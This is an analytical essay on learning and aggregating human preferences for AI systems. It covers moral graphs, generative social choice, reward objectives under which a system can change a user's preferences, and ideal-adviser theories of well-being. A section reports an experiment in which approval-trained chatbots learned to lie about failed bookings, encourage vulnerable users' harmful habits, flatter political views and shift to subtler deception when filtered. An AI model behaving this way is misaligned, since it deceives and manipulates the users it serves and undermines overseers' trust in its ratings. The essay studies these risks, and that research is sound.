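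A larger problem for the fall rule is that people can agree on principles without agreeing on what to do. Ana's father and brother would probably both vote for "The AI should protect people's privacy" and "The AI should help keep people safe". Both principles could easily pass, but the assistant would still have to choose between them when they conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. High agreement may therefore mean only that nobody has yet asked people how to resolve these conflicts.

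### Values that people consider wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues consider principles like these too vague, and they also object to averaging people's values. They argue that people's values change as they learn, so an average discards what the people who have learned most could teach the others. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

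A chatbot interviewed each participant about what she pays attention to when making similar choices. It turned her answers into a "values card", which she could edit. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect or when she had lived by it.

Participants then read short stories, written by a language model, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result is a moral graph, which in this study had 85 values and 100 arrows.

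The leading values were found using PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages. Each arrow points from one value to another that people think is wiser. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other high-scoring values. Suppose people think that respecting a resident's wishes is wiser than following rules, and that helping him work out his wishes is wiser still. Helping him work out his wishes then gets some credit for the first comparison as well as the second.

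About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if others had not voted their value the wisest. The graph contained only one small cycle. These results are encouraging for such divisive topics, but the stories may have helped create the agreement, because the researchers instructed the language model to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Researchers could test this by giving other participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also said she had become wiser, the graph's arrow between the two values would reflect the storytelling.

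Participants selected cards written for their own topic 38.2% of the time and cards written for other topics 38.3% of the time, which is hard to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues take it as evidence that the values apply in new situations. It could also mean that many cards contain advice general enough to suit almost any topic, and they criticized principles for being that general.

The moral graph accounts for changing preferences more fully than the other two methods because it records the direction of change. But its arrows represent what participants think of someone else's change of mind in a story. Ana could agree that the character had become wiser and still rank her own options as before.

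### Statements for groups of different sizes

Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their opinions on abortion policy. They used a language model to produce five statements that together represent the range of views, rather than trying to find a single winner. The model predicts how well any statement would represent each person, and it writes new statements that should appeal to a particular group.

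With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. The set of five is unfair if there is a group of at least 20 people who would all consider some other statement excellent, but who are each represented by one they consider less than excellent. Fish and colleagues prove that their method always satisfies this fairness rule if the language model's predictions and drafting are perfect.

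Real models are not perfect, so the researchers tested the statements on another 100 people, whom they matched to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a fairly strong test because the people were new and couldn't simply have recognised their own words.

The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) allows statements of different lengths and gives more space to more common opinions. Otherwise, a summary could give one paragraph to a view held by 90% of people and another to the opposite view held by 10%, making opinion look evenly divided.

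A set of statements doesn't determine which fall rule the building's manager should choose. If the assistant can follow a different rule in each flat, she may not need to choose, and personal reward models like those of Blair and colleagues would be more useful. Where everyone needs the same rule, writing new options could help more than the summary. Suppose a language model suggests giving the resident a minute to reply before alerting the relatives. If all three groups rank this second, it beats each of A, Q and N by two votes to one, even though it is nobody's first choice. The manager should still ask the families to rank the new option, because the model predicts their rankings from what they said before they had considered it.

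### When people keep changing their minds

The platform built by Low and colleagues, where AI agents deliberate for their users, has no final round. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the platform then recalculates the group's preferred statement. This prevents outdated answers if people check what their agents have done. To encourage checking, the platform sends each user a weekly email about an action their agent took that seems likely to misrepresent them.

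The system also has to handle options that appear after people have voted. When someone adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it counts towards the result until the agents reconsider. Low and colleagues describe this as an unbiased starting point, but it is still a guess about a preference that the user may never have formed.

Continuous revision suits a fall rule less well than a public statement, because residents need to know what the assistant will do tonight. The manager could instead fix one date for the decision and another for reviewing it. Before the decision, she could assign families at random to discussions on different topics and compare the winners. If Q wins after every discussion, the choice of topic matters much less. If different options win, she could bring everyone together, show them the results, and let them choose again.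 She should announce the voting rule before anyone sees those results, so that she can't pick whichever rule gives the winner she prefers.

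## What happens when the system that learns preferences can also change them?

The building's manager could sway the families by accident when she picked a topic for the evening. An AI system that learns from people's approval could end up swaying them systematically. Suppose the assistant's developer trains it to raise the weekly ratings that families give it. The assistant could raise them by handling falls better, or by talking families out of caring about privacy, since people who don't mind being watched are easier to please. The developer couldn't tell from the ratings alone which had happened.

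### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, in which the reward function can change too. They write θ for the person's "cognitive state", and each θ has its own reward function. The rule for what happens next becomes

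P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. A single action can therefore change both the world and how the person judges it.

The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate them. If Ana changes her mind after learning about the false alarms, that counts as a change in her reward function. So influence here includes teaching her a fact as well as manipulating her.

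The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The paper's appendix gives a full set of rewards for an example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
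| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob also has a view about how the system should treat the other. Original Bob wouldn't want to see the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist would want the system to keep showing it even if he lost interest. No policy is best by both standards, so a designer has to decide which Bob's scores to use.

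### Scoring by what Bob thinks at the time

Scoring each step by what Bob thinks at that step seems natural. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The first push then scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and every later push scores 100.

| Steps planned | Total from always pushing | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
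| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A system that plans more than two steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Defending the result on the grounds that Bob ends up more satisfied assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other, and that adding them up makes sense. Another of the paper's examples makes these assumptions hard to accept. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so both selves prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 45 (0 + 20 + 25). The system would influence her against the wishes of both selves because her influenced self gives higher scores.

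### Scoring by what he thinks afterwards, or at the start

If Bob's final view determines the score for every step, the system has an even stronger incentive to push him. One push turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores that push at 100. If the system does nothing, his view stays the same and he scores that choice at 10. The first push no longer lowers the system's score, so it will push even if it plans only one step ahead.

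RLHF resembles this objective when people judge a response after reading it, because the response may already have influenced them. Flattering them or hiding a flaw can make their judgement more favourable. But the comparison is loose, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on simplifying assumptions about how the training works.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial view protects him if he starts out as original Bob. But if the designer learns his reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his old outlook, the system would push him out of it again, a problem called reward lock-in. Similarly, if a user endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when the developer learns his preferences, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging that thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Learning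 his preferences again later may not help, because he will probably repeat the view the system has locked in.

A system scored by the person's initial view can also have a reason to change that view, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. By his initial standards, the best thing his AI assistant can do is motivate him, so it does. Once Derek is living as a poet, he hates it and scores every step at −10, but the assistant goes on encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

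Perhaps the designer should decide case by case which version of the person has better judgement, since the rewards don't determine this. In an appendix example with the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana but with original Bob. Any objective that depends only on the structure and the numbers has to treat the two cases the same way.

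### Long plans and short plans

Trying to change a user's preferences often lowers the assistant's ratings at first and raises them later. Suppose Ana rates the assistant 6 out of 10 each week. If it spent four weeks trying to persuade her that privacy doesn't matter, she would get annoyed and rate it 2 in those weeks, then 8 each week afterward. The assistant would lose 16 points over the four weeks and then gain 2 a week, so an assistant that maximizes its total ratings would try to persuade her if it plans more than 12 weeks ahead.

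Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward, in cases with two reward functions, actions whose effects are certain, and an irreversible change. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy will change the person once the planning horizon is long enough. The proof doesn't cover Bob's case because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

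Short planning horizons, which the theorem makes look attractive, prevent only some kinds of influence. A system that plans one step ahead can't discover a strategy that takes ten steps, and it has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later. But some influence is rewarded immediately and does its harm afterwards. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. If the system plans only one step ahead, its plan accounts only for the click. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could make it worthwhile for the system to encourage addictive habits.

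The horizons at which a system has no incentive to influence preferences don't always lie on one side of a single cutoff. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward per step eventually falling below zero. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

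It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos greedily, picking those it predicted would add the most watch time over the whole session. If a company keeps retraining such a system on data from its latest version, the predictions come to reflect the effects of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, this process ends at the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real predictions are noisier and users' habits shift, so how close real systems get to that policy is an open question.

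### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose scores count. They say an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had always done nothing. The system doesn't have to aim for this change. The table assumes that Bob starts with his original outlook.

| Objective | What it optimises | Best policy for Bob | How it can fail |
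|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person as she is at that step | Push, if planning more than two steps ahead | It rewards changing people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Every step, scored by the person as she is at the end | Push | It ignores any objection she had before the change |
| Initial reward | Every step, scored by the person as she was at the start | Do nothing | It can lock in her starting view, or change her in ways she later hates |
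| Natural shifts reward | Each step, scored by the person she would probably have been at that step without the system | Do nothing | It gives up on improvements she wouldn't have reached alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her development as it would have been | Do nothing | It excludes helpful influence too, and often leaves little but inaction |
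| Myopic reward | The current step only, scored by the person as she is now | Do nothing | It misses delayed harm, such as the effect of clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step, scored by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to make that choice, and the best policy may still lead her away from the chosen view |
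| ParetoUD | A policy that scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function she could reach | Do nothing | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Doing nothing is a good choice in Bob's case, but several of these objectives lead to it because they rule out nearly all influence. An assistant that never affected what anyone wanted could hardly teach or offer therapy.

ParetoUD is the most careful attempt to allow a system some influence over preferences. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher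 all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. An AI system may therefore encourage either career, even though the cook and the teacher would disagree about which is better.

In Bob's case, the requirement permits only inaction. Original Bob scores each push at −100 and each step of inaction at 10, so a single push violates it. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will happen in many settings. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

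### What counts as doing nothing?

That question makes sense for a feed of conspiracy videos, but less sense for a system meant to help people think, because a person may have come to it to find out whether she should change her mind.

Suppose a balanced dialogue about the fall rule is equally likely to leave Ana preferring "alert at once" or "ask him first", and the assistant then follows the rule she prefers. Each version of Ana gives 10 points to the rule she prefers and −5 to the other. If the assistant's factory setting is "alert at once", skipping the dialogue is worth 10 to the Ana who prefers alerting. The dialogue is worth only 2.5 to her, the average of 10 and −5, so it fails the ParetoUD test however fair its questions are.

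If the factory setting is instead "never alert anybody", which both versions of Ana score at −10, the dialogue passes, because it is still worth 2.5 to each of them. The dialogue itself hasn't changed, so the result depends on a default that an engineer may have picked without much thought.

The test has another problem in this second case. The assistant could also pass it by skipping the dialogue and imposing "alert at once", which would be worth 10 to one Ana and −5 to the other, better than −10 for both. The reward functions score only outcomes, so letting Ana work out her own view adds nothing to the score. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest letting people evaluate the change from one reward function to another. Ana could then say that she minds being talked into a rule but doesn't mind reaching it through reflection.

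For many systems, it isn't clear what inaction would be, since a recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, the researchers counted ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran argue that the baseline should depend on the setting. They would compare an educational system with a human tutor, for instance. They also point out that leaving someone alone is a poor standard when her existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

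Both points are fair, but a more demanding baseline requires the judgement that using inaction as the baseline was meant to avoid. A developer who compares the dialogue with a good human adviser first has to say what good advice about the fall rule looks like. Reporting the results against several baselines, such as the factory setting, a printed leaflet and a human adviser, would be more informative. If the dialogue looks acceptable beside only one of them, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

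### Chatbots trained on approval

Bob is a toy example, and incentives on paper don't show that real training methods will find these strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models. They started from a small chatbot that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and let other language models play the users. After each conversation, the simulated user gave feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. They tried four settings:

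- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
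- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged only them.

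Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply raises their approval by 1 point but lowers everyone else's by 1 point. Using the reply on everyone lowers average approval by 0.96 points (0.02 − 0.98), while using it only on vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02. That gain is tiny, but it can be enough for training to teach the chatbot to target vulnerable users whenever it can tell the two groups apart, an ability that personalisation also requires.

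Common safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, the harm in therapy conversations barely decreased. The chatbot scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, though, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, this led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

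These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment is fairly direct evidence that short horizons don't remove the problem. It is much weaker evidence about long plans. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

The experiment also can't show lasting changes in what people want, since all its users were simulated. Those users mostly kept their preferences. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the political users already held their opinions, so the chatbot exploited preferences rather than changing them. In the booking setting, the chatbot mainly gave users a false belief. The closest match to Bob is the advice setting, where users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

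Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led language models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators came away with false beliefs about the answers, which is different from having their preferences changed.

Experiments on social media come closer to the comparison with inaction. Kanwal and Tran describe one from before the 2018 US elections in which researchers assigned people at random to give up Facebook. Those people followed the news less, were less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, so their opinions differed from what they would have been with the platform. But they also lost access to friends' posts and shared news articles, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm. Researchers could use the same design to study approval-trained chatbots, by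 assigning real users at random to different versions and asking them what they want some months after they stop using the chatbot.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will influence preferences whatever developers do. Their approach, constructive alignment, limits that influence. A system should try to improve a person's well-being, as best the system can estimate it, while meeting five conditions.

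| Condition | What it asks of the system | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values within a limit | How far each of these favours different actions |
| Reflective endorsement | Lead to a result she accepts when she looks back on it | How much she would rather have taken another available course |
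| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to where they would have been under a baseline policy | Her preferences under both policies |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | The error in those beliefs |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when it is less sure what she wants | How much control she has over what happens next |

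Several of the conditions are easy to satisfy in the wrong way when used alone. The assistant could reduce conflict among Ana's values by persuading her to stop caring about privacy. Bob would endorse his conversion once it was complete, because reflective endorsement, like final reward, depends on the person's final view. A one-sided list of true facts could make Ana's beliefs more accurate and still steer her.

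The conditions work better together. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's conversion fails the accuracy condition, and it probably also moves him too far from the baseline. Steering with true facts is harder to catch, and bounded influence is the main safeguard against it.

The formula for bounded influence can miss influence because it compares only the person's average preferences under the system with her average preferences under the baseline. Suppose Ana's preferences lie on a scale from 0, where she considers only privacy, to 1, where she considers only safety. Without the assistant she would be at 0.5, and its questions are equally likely to move her to 0.1 or 0.9. Her average is still 0.5, so the formula gives an influence of zero. The definition Carroll and colleagues use would count this as influence, because it compares all possible outcomes and their probabilities.

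The formula also adds up the difference at every step and limits the total. If the assistant teaches Ana something useful that permanently moves her by 0.1, the total grows by 0.1 every week. With a limit of 2, that one lesson would reach the limit in 20 weeks. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their extra condition limits her distance from the baseline at each moment, so Ana could move the full permitted distance in one evening. A designer could fix these problems by comparing whole distributions and measuring the change from one week to the next.

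Measuring preferences is the harder part, because nobody can observe them directly. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent preferences, which distance to use, what the baseline should be and how much change to allow. They present their proposal as an outline for further research and report no experiment.

Factual accuracy is the easiest condition to check. Suppose Ana thinks that 10% of the assistant's alerts are false alarms, and the real figure is 40%. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, averages the squared gap between a forecast and what happens. Ana's score is 0.33, and it would fall to 0.24 if she learned the true rate. A developer can calculate this from its own records, but no similar record exists for how much she ought to care about privacy.

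A developer could measure bounded influence for groups by randomly assigning customers to the assistant or a baseline. The questions that measure their preferences might also change those preferences, so both groups would need to answer the same questions. Inner coherence would be much harder to check because it would require separate measurements of what Ana wants now and what she values, and a reminder of her father's privacy could change both.

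Kanwal and Tran propose that requirements grow with a system's influence. A system with limited, temporary effects may need only a simple model of preferences, while one that persists for years and adapts to its users needs stronger guarantees. Ana's assistant would need the stronger guarantees. Its developer would have a commercial reason to choose a lenient baseline and limit, so somebody outside the company should set both before the results come in.

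## Whose judgement should count: the person before deliberating, after, or under ideal conditions?

Even with an independent limit on the assistant's influence, people will change their minds while they use it, and the assistant will have to choose which view to act on. Suppose Ana chose "alert at once" in March, but after an evening with the set-up dialogue in April she prefers "ask him first", and her father falls that night.

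Carroll and colleagues pose the same problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better for her health and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

### The earlier view or the later one

The best argument for following the earlier Alice is that she foresaw this and asked for protection against it. Her first instruction also gives outsiders a standard for judging what the assistant does to her. In a second version of the story, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. By her later standards nothing has gone wrong, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

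But following the earlier view preserves its mistakes. If Ana learned about the assistant's false alarms in April, holding her to her March answer would mean acting on an error she has already corrected. The main reason to prefer her April answer is that it draws on everything she knew in March plus an evening's thought. But it could also have come from a leading question or tiredness. Her approval afterwards does little to rule this out, since Bob would have approved of his conversion too.

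Sometimes the two views don't conflict. In March the assistant could have asked Ana what would justify changing the rule. She might have said that frequent false alarms would, but a complaint from her brother wouldn't. If she then changes her mind because of frequent false alarms, the assistant can follow her new answer, since she accepted that reason in March. This works only for reasons she can anticipate. If she learns nothing new in April and simply comes to care more about privacy, her March and April selves disagree about what matters, and the assistant can't satisfy both.

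### What a better-informed Ana would want

Some philosophers would set both answers aside and ask what Ana would prefer under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and he would agree as soon as anyone explained this to him.

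Ideal-adviser theories apply the same thought to a whole life. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances and reasoned without error. Michael Smith defends a related account of what people have reason to do, based on what they would want if they were fully rational.

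The phrase "want himself to want" matters because a fully informed Ana would know as much about falls as any geriatric nurse, so she might have no use for an assistant herself. Railton asks what she would want for the actual Ana, who isn't a nurse and can't be in the flat all day.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions, that something can be good for a person only if it is connected to what moves her or could move her, and that her motives improve when she understands the facts. An ideal adviser seems to fit both, since the advice comes from Ana's own motives once she understands the facts.

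### Could one adviser know what every life is like?

Suppose Ana is wondering whether to give up her job and move in with her father as his carer. To advise her, the ideal Ana has to know what that life would be like, and also what it would be like to stay in her job and rely on the assistant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel doubts that a single adviser could know this. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of his 1994 argument and the replies to it, sorts the possible advisers into three kinds:

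- An adviser who studies the lives without living them. She may miss whatever people can learn only from experience.
- A serial adviser, who lives one life after another and remembers them all. After ten years as a carer she wouldn't experience the job in the city as Ana would, because Ana would come to it without those ten years.
- An amnesiac adviser, who forgets each life before she starts the next. Each verdict then comes from someone who knows only one life. If the verdicts conflict, somebody has to combine them.

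The amnesiac adviser brings back the problem of aggregation, this time within one person. Ana consulted an ideal self because her own judgements conflicted, but she now has several ideal selves whose judgements must be combined.

Sobel also argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits these theories remove help shape how people value things. Ana's patience with her father might depend on not knowing how many years of care lie ahead. Someone who knew the number could be a poor judge of how much that patience is worth to her.

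Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives. She questions the authority of this ideal as well as its feasibility. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that Rosati starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had experienced a thousand lives might care about things that don't matter to Ana, and it isn't obvious why Ana should take her advice.

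Defenders have responded by requiring less of the adviser. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could judge a life without having lived it, using facts that people can state. Murphy notes that a theory that requires less information might avoid the objections altogether.

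These replies are fairly convincing for the fall rule. The adviser needs to know how often the assistant raises false alarms, what several hours on a cold floor do to an old man, and how much he minds being watched, but she doesn't need to have lived every life open to Ana. The replies are less convincing for the decision to become a carer, because Ana mostly wants to know what it feels like, year after year.

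### Extrapolating what people want

Full information still wouldn't resolve conflicts among Ana's own convictions. The philosopher John Rawls described a method in which a person goes back and forth between her general principles and her judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. Ana might hold that nobody should overrule a competent adult, and also that the assistant should call for help if her father refuses it while confused and bleeding. She could give up one of these, or decide that confusion means he isn't competent at that moment. Each solution is coherent, but the method doesn't determine how much weight a principle should have against a strong reaction to a case, so two careful people with the same starting convictions could finish with different ones.

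Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating much further, and for everyone. He wanted a superintelligent AI to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others from Steve. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so the murder is not part of his extrapolated volition.

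Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy, and calls the list ad hoc:

- Spread is unpredictability. Ana's extrapolated view has a lot of spread if it could easily come out either way.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Ana would complain about an alert if she got one and complain about the silence if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated view to the person as she is now. At a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

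In this scheme, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The system also needs more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

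That caution makes sense for decisions that can wait. It suits the fall rule less well, because an assistant that shuts down has in effect chosen "never alert anybody". Yudkowsky's advice for human helpers is more useful here. He thinks they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. Ana's assistant could follow the same rule by explaining why a better-informed Ana would choose differently, then following Ana's own answer if she still disagrees.

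The rule would also guard against a practical danger. Nobody can observe the ideal Ana, so an AI system that claims to follow her wishes is following its own prediction of them. If the developer's opinions have influenced that prediction, the system may present those opinions to Ana as what the ideal Ana would want.

### When equally good conditions lead to different answers

Ideal conditions can also fail to produce a single answer. Suppose Ana will read 30 reasons for alerting at once and 30 equally good reasons for asking first. Each reason moves her one point towards the side it supports, but only half a point if she already leans the other way. If she first reads all the reasons for alerting, she moves 30 points towards alerting and then 15 points back, finishing 15 points in favour of alerting. In the opposite order, she finishes 15 points in favour of asking. Alternating the reasons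 doesn't help, because the first one makes her lean towards its side, and every reason for the other side then counts half.

After reading the same 60 reasons, the two Anas want different things. The gap between them grows with the number of reasons, from 3 points with three reasons on each side to 30 points with 30. Real people may not discount reasons this regularly, but query theory predicts something similar.

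How much this path dependence matters depends on whether Ana is discovering a preference or constructing one. If she already has a preference about the fall rule, the two results are measurements of it, and at least one is wrong. A researcher can look for the order that distorts it less, or average over many orders and hope the errors cancel. If she is constructing her preference, there may be no existing preference to measure, and whoever chooses the reading order also decides what she will want. Averaging the two results then gives a score of zero, a view she doesn't hold after either order.

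The philosopher David Enoch raised a related objection in 2005, which *Against utilitarianism* quotes. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right, and a fresh battery would not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, removing bias from Ana's thinking has a clear purpose if her thinking tracks some independent fact about what is good for her. But ideal-adviser theories usually say that the adviser's response makes something good for her, so they need another reason to prefer one set of conditions to another.

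Ana might not be able to settle the conditions herself. She might be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about the fall rule, and her answer might change after a bad night's sleep. Asking the ideal Ana to choose is circular, because nobody can identify her until the conditions are fixed. Ana's approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing would also leave her approving of it.

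Idealisation still has a more modest use despite these problems. Suppose 100 versions of Ana think through the considerations in different orders, each under reasonable conditions. Fifty-five prefer alerting at once, 45 prefer asking first, and none wants her father to lie on the floor all night. Their agreement is good evidence that "never alert anybody" would be a mistake for her, whichever version counts as ideal. The 55–45 split isn't evidence that alerting at once is right. Ana can treat these versions of herself as advisers who disagree, but she still has to choose between the two rules.

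### When the choice changes the chooser

Some decisions change what a person cares about, so she can't simply consult her present preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people in this way transformative. Becoming a parent is a standard example, and Ana might have such an experience if she moves in with her father. She can't fully know beforehand what caring for him would be like, and doing it could change how much her career matters to her.

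Suppose Ana now scores moving in at −4 and staying in her job at 3. If she moved in, she would come to score that life at 6, while if she stayed, she would still score her job at 3. Her present view favours staying, but she will probably be glad of whichever choice she makes.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a chooser give weight to her past, present and future selves. If Ana's future self gets a weight of w and her present self gets the rest, moving in is worth −4(1 − w) + 6w, or −4 + 10w. Staying is worth 3 at any weight, so moving in is better when w is above 0.7. Her past selves could also get some weight. If she promised her mother at twenty that she would look after him, giving weight to that past self could change which option is better.

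This makes the disagreement precise, but Ana still has to choose the weights. She also has to assume, as with Bob's scores, that a point means the same to each self. The arithmetic would be identical if her future self gave the 6 because a cult had taught her to love obedience. Most people would want to know how the future self came about before giving her any weight.

Agnes Callard's work on aspiration helps distinguish some of these cases. She argues that people can change their values rationally by working towards something whose worth they only partly understand at first. If Ana suspects she is missing something by seeing her father only on Sundays, and spends a month with him to find out, she forms her later view as part of a project she started herself.

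People also adjust their preferences to poor options. The philosopher Jon Elster is well known for studying these adaptive preferences, and the usual illustration is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Ana's father may say that he would rather nobody knew when he falls. If his last two falls led to a family row about care homes, he may have stopped wanting help because it came with the threat of being moved into one. Both his earlier and later answers would reflect this, and so might his answer after a long, calm conversation in which nobody mentioned any other kind of help.

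The assistant could improve a person's options before asking what he wants. If a man who wanted to hide a fall from his family changed his mind once they promised not to discuss care homes, his earlier answer was partly about avoiding that argument. But dismissing every adapted preference would be a mistake. A man who takes up chess when his knees no longer allow hill walking may really love chess, and he has no reason to think less of his new taste because it followed a loss.

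### Judging how a preference formed

These cases all depend on how the new preference came about, and a procedural answer makes that the test. Two of Ana's neighbours might end up with the same love of privacy, one after years of living among strangers and the other after repeated threatening messages, and only the first change would be legitimate. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant could prevent a legitimate change by hiding articles about surveillance from Ana to keep her content with her March answer. This would interfere with her as surely as talking her out of that answer.

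It is much harder to say which processes are legitimate. Several plausible tests misjudge cases in both directions:

| Test | A bad change that passes | A good change that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person had accurate information | A company selling alarms tells Ana only about falls that ended in death, and every story is true | A false rumour that her father wept about being watched makes Ana consider his privacy for the first time |
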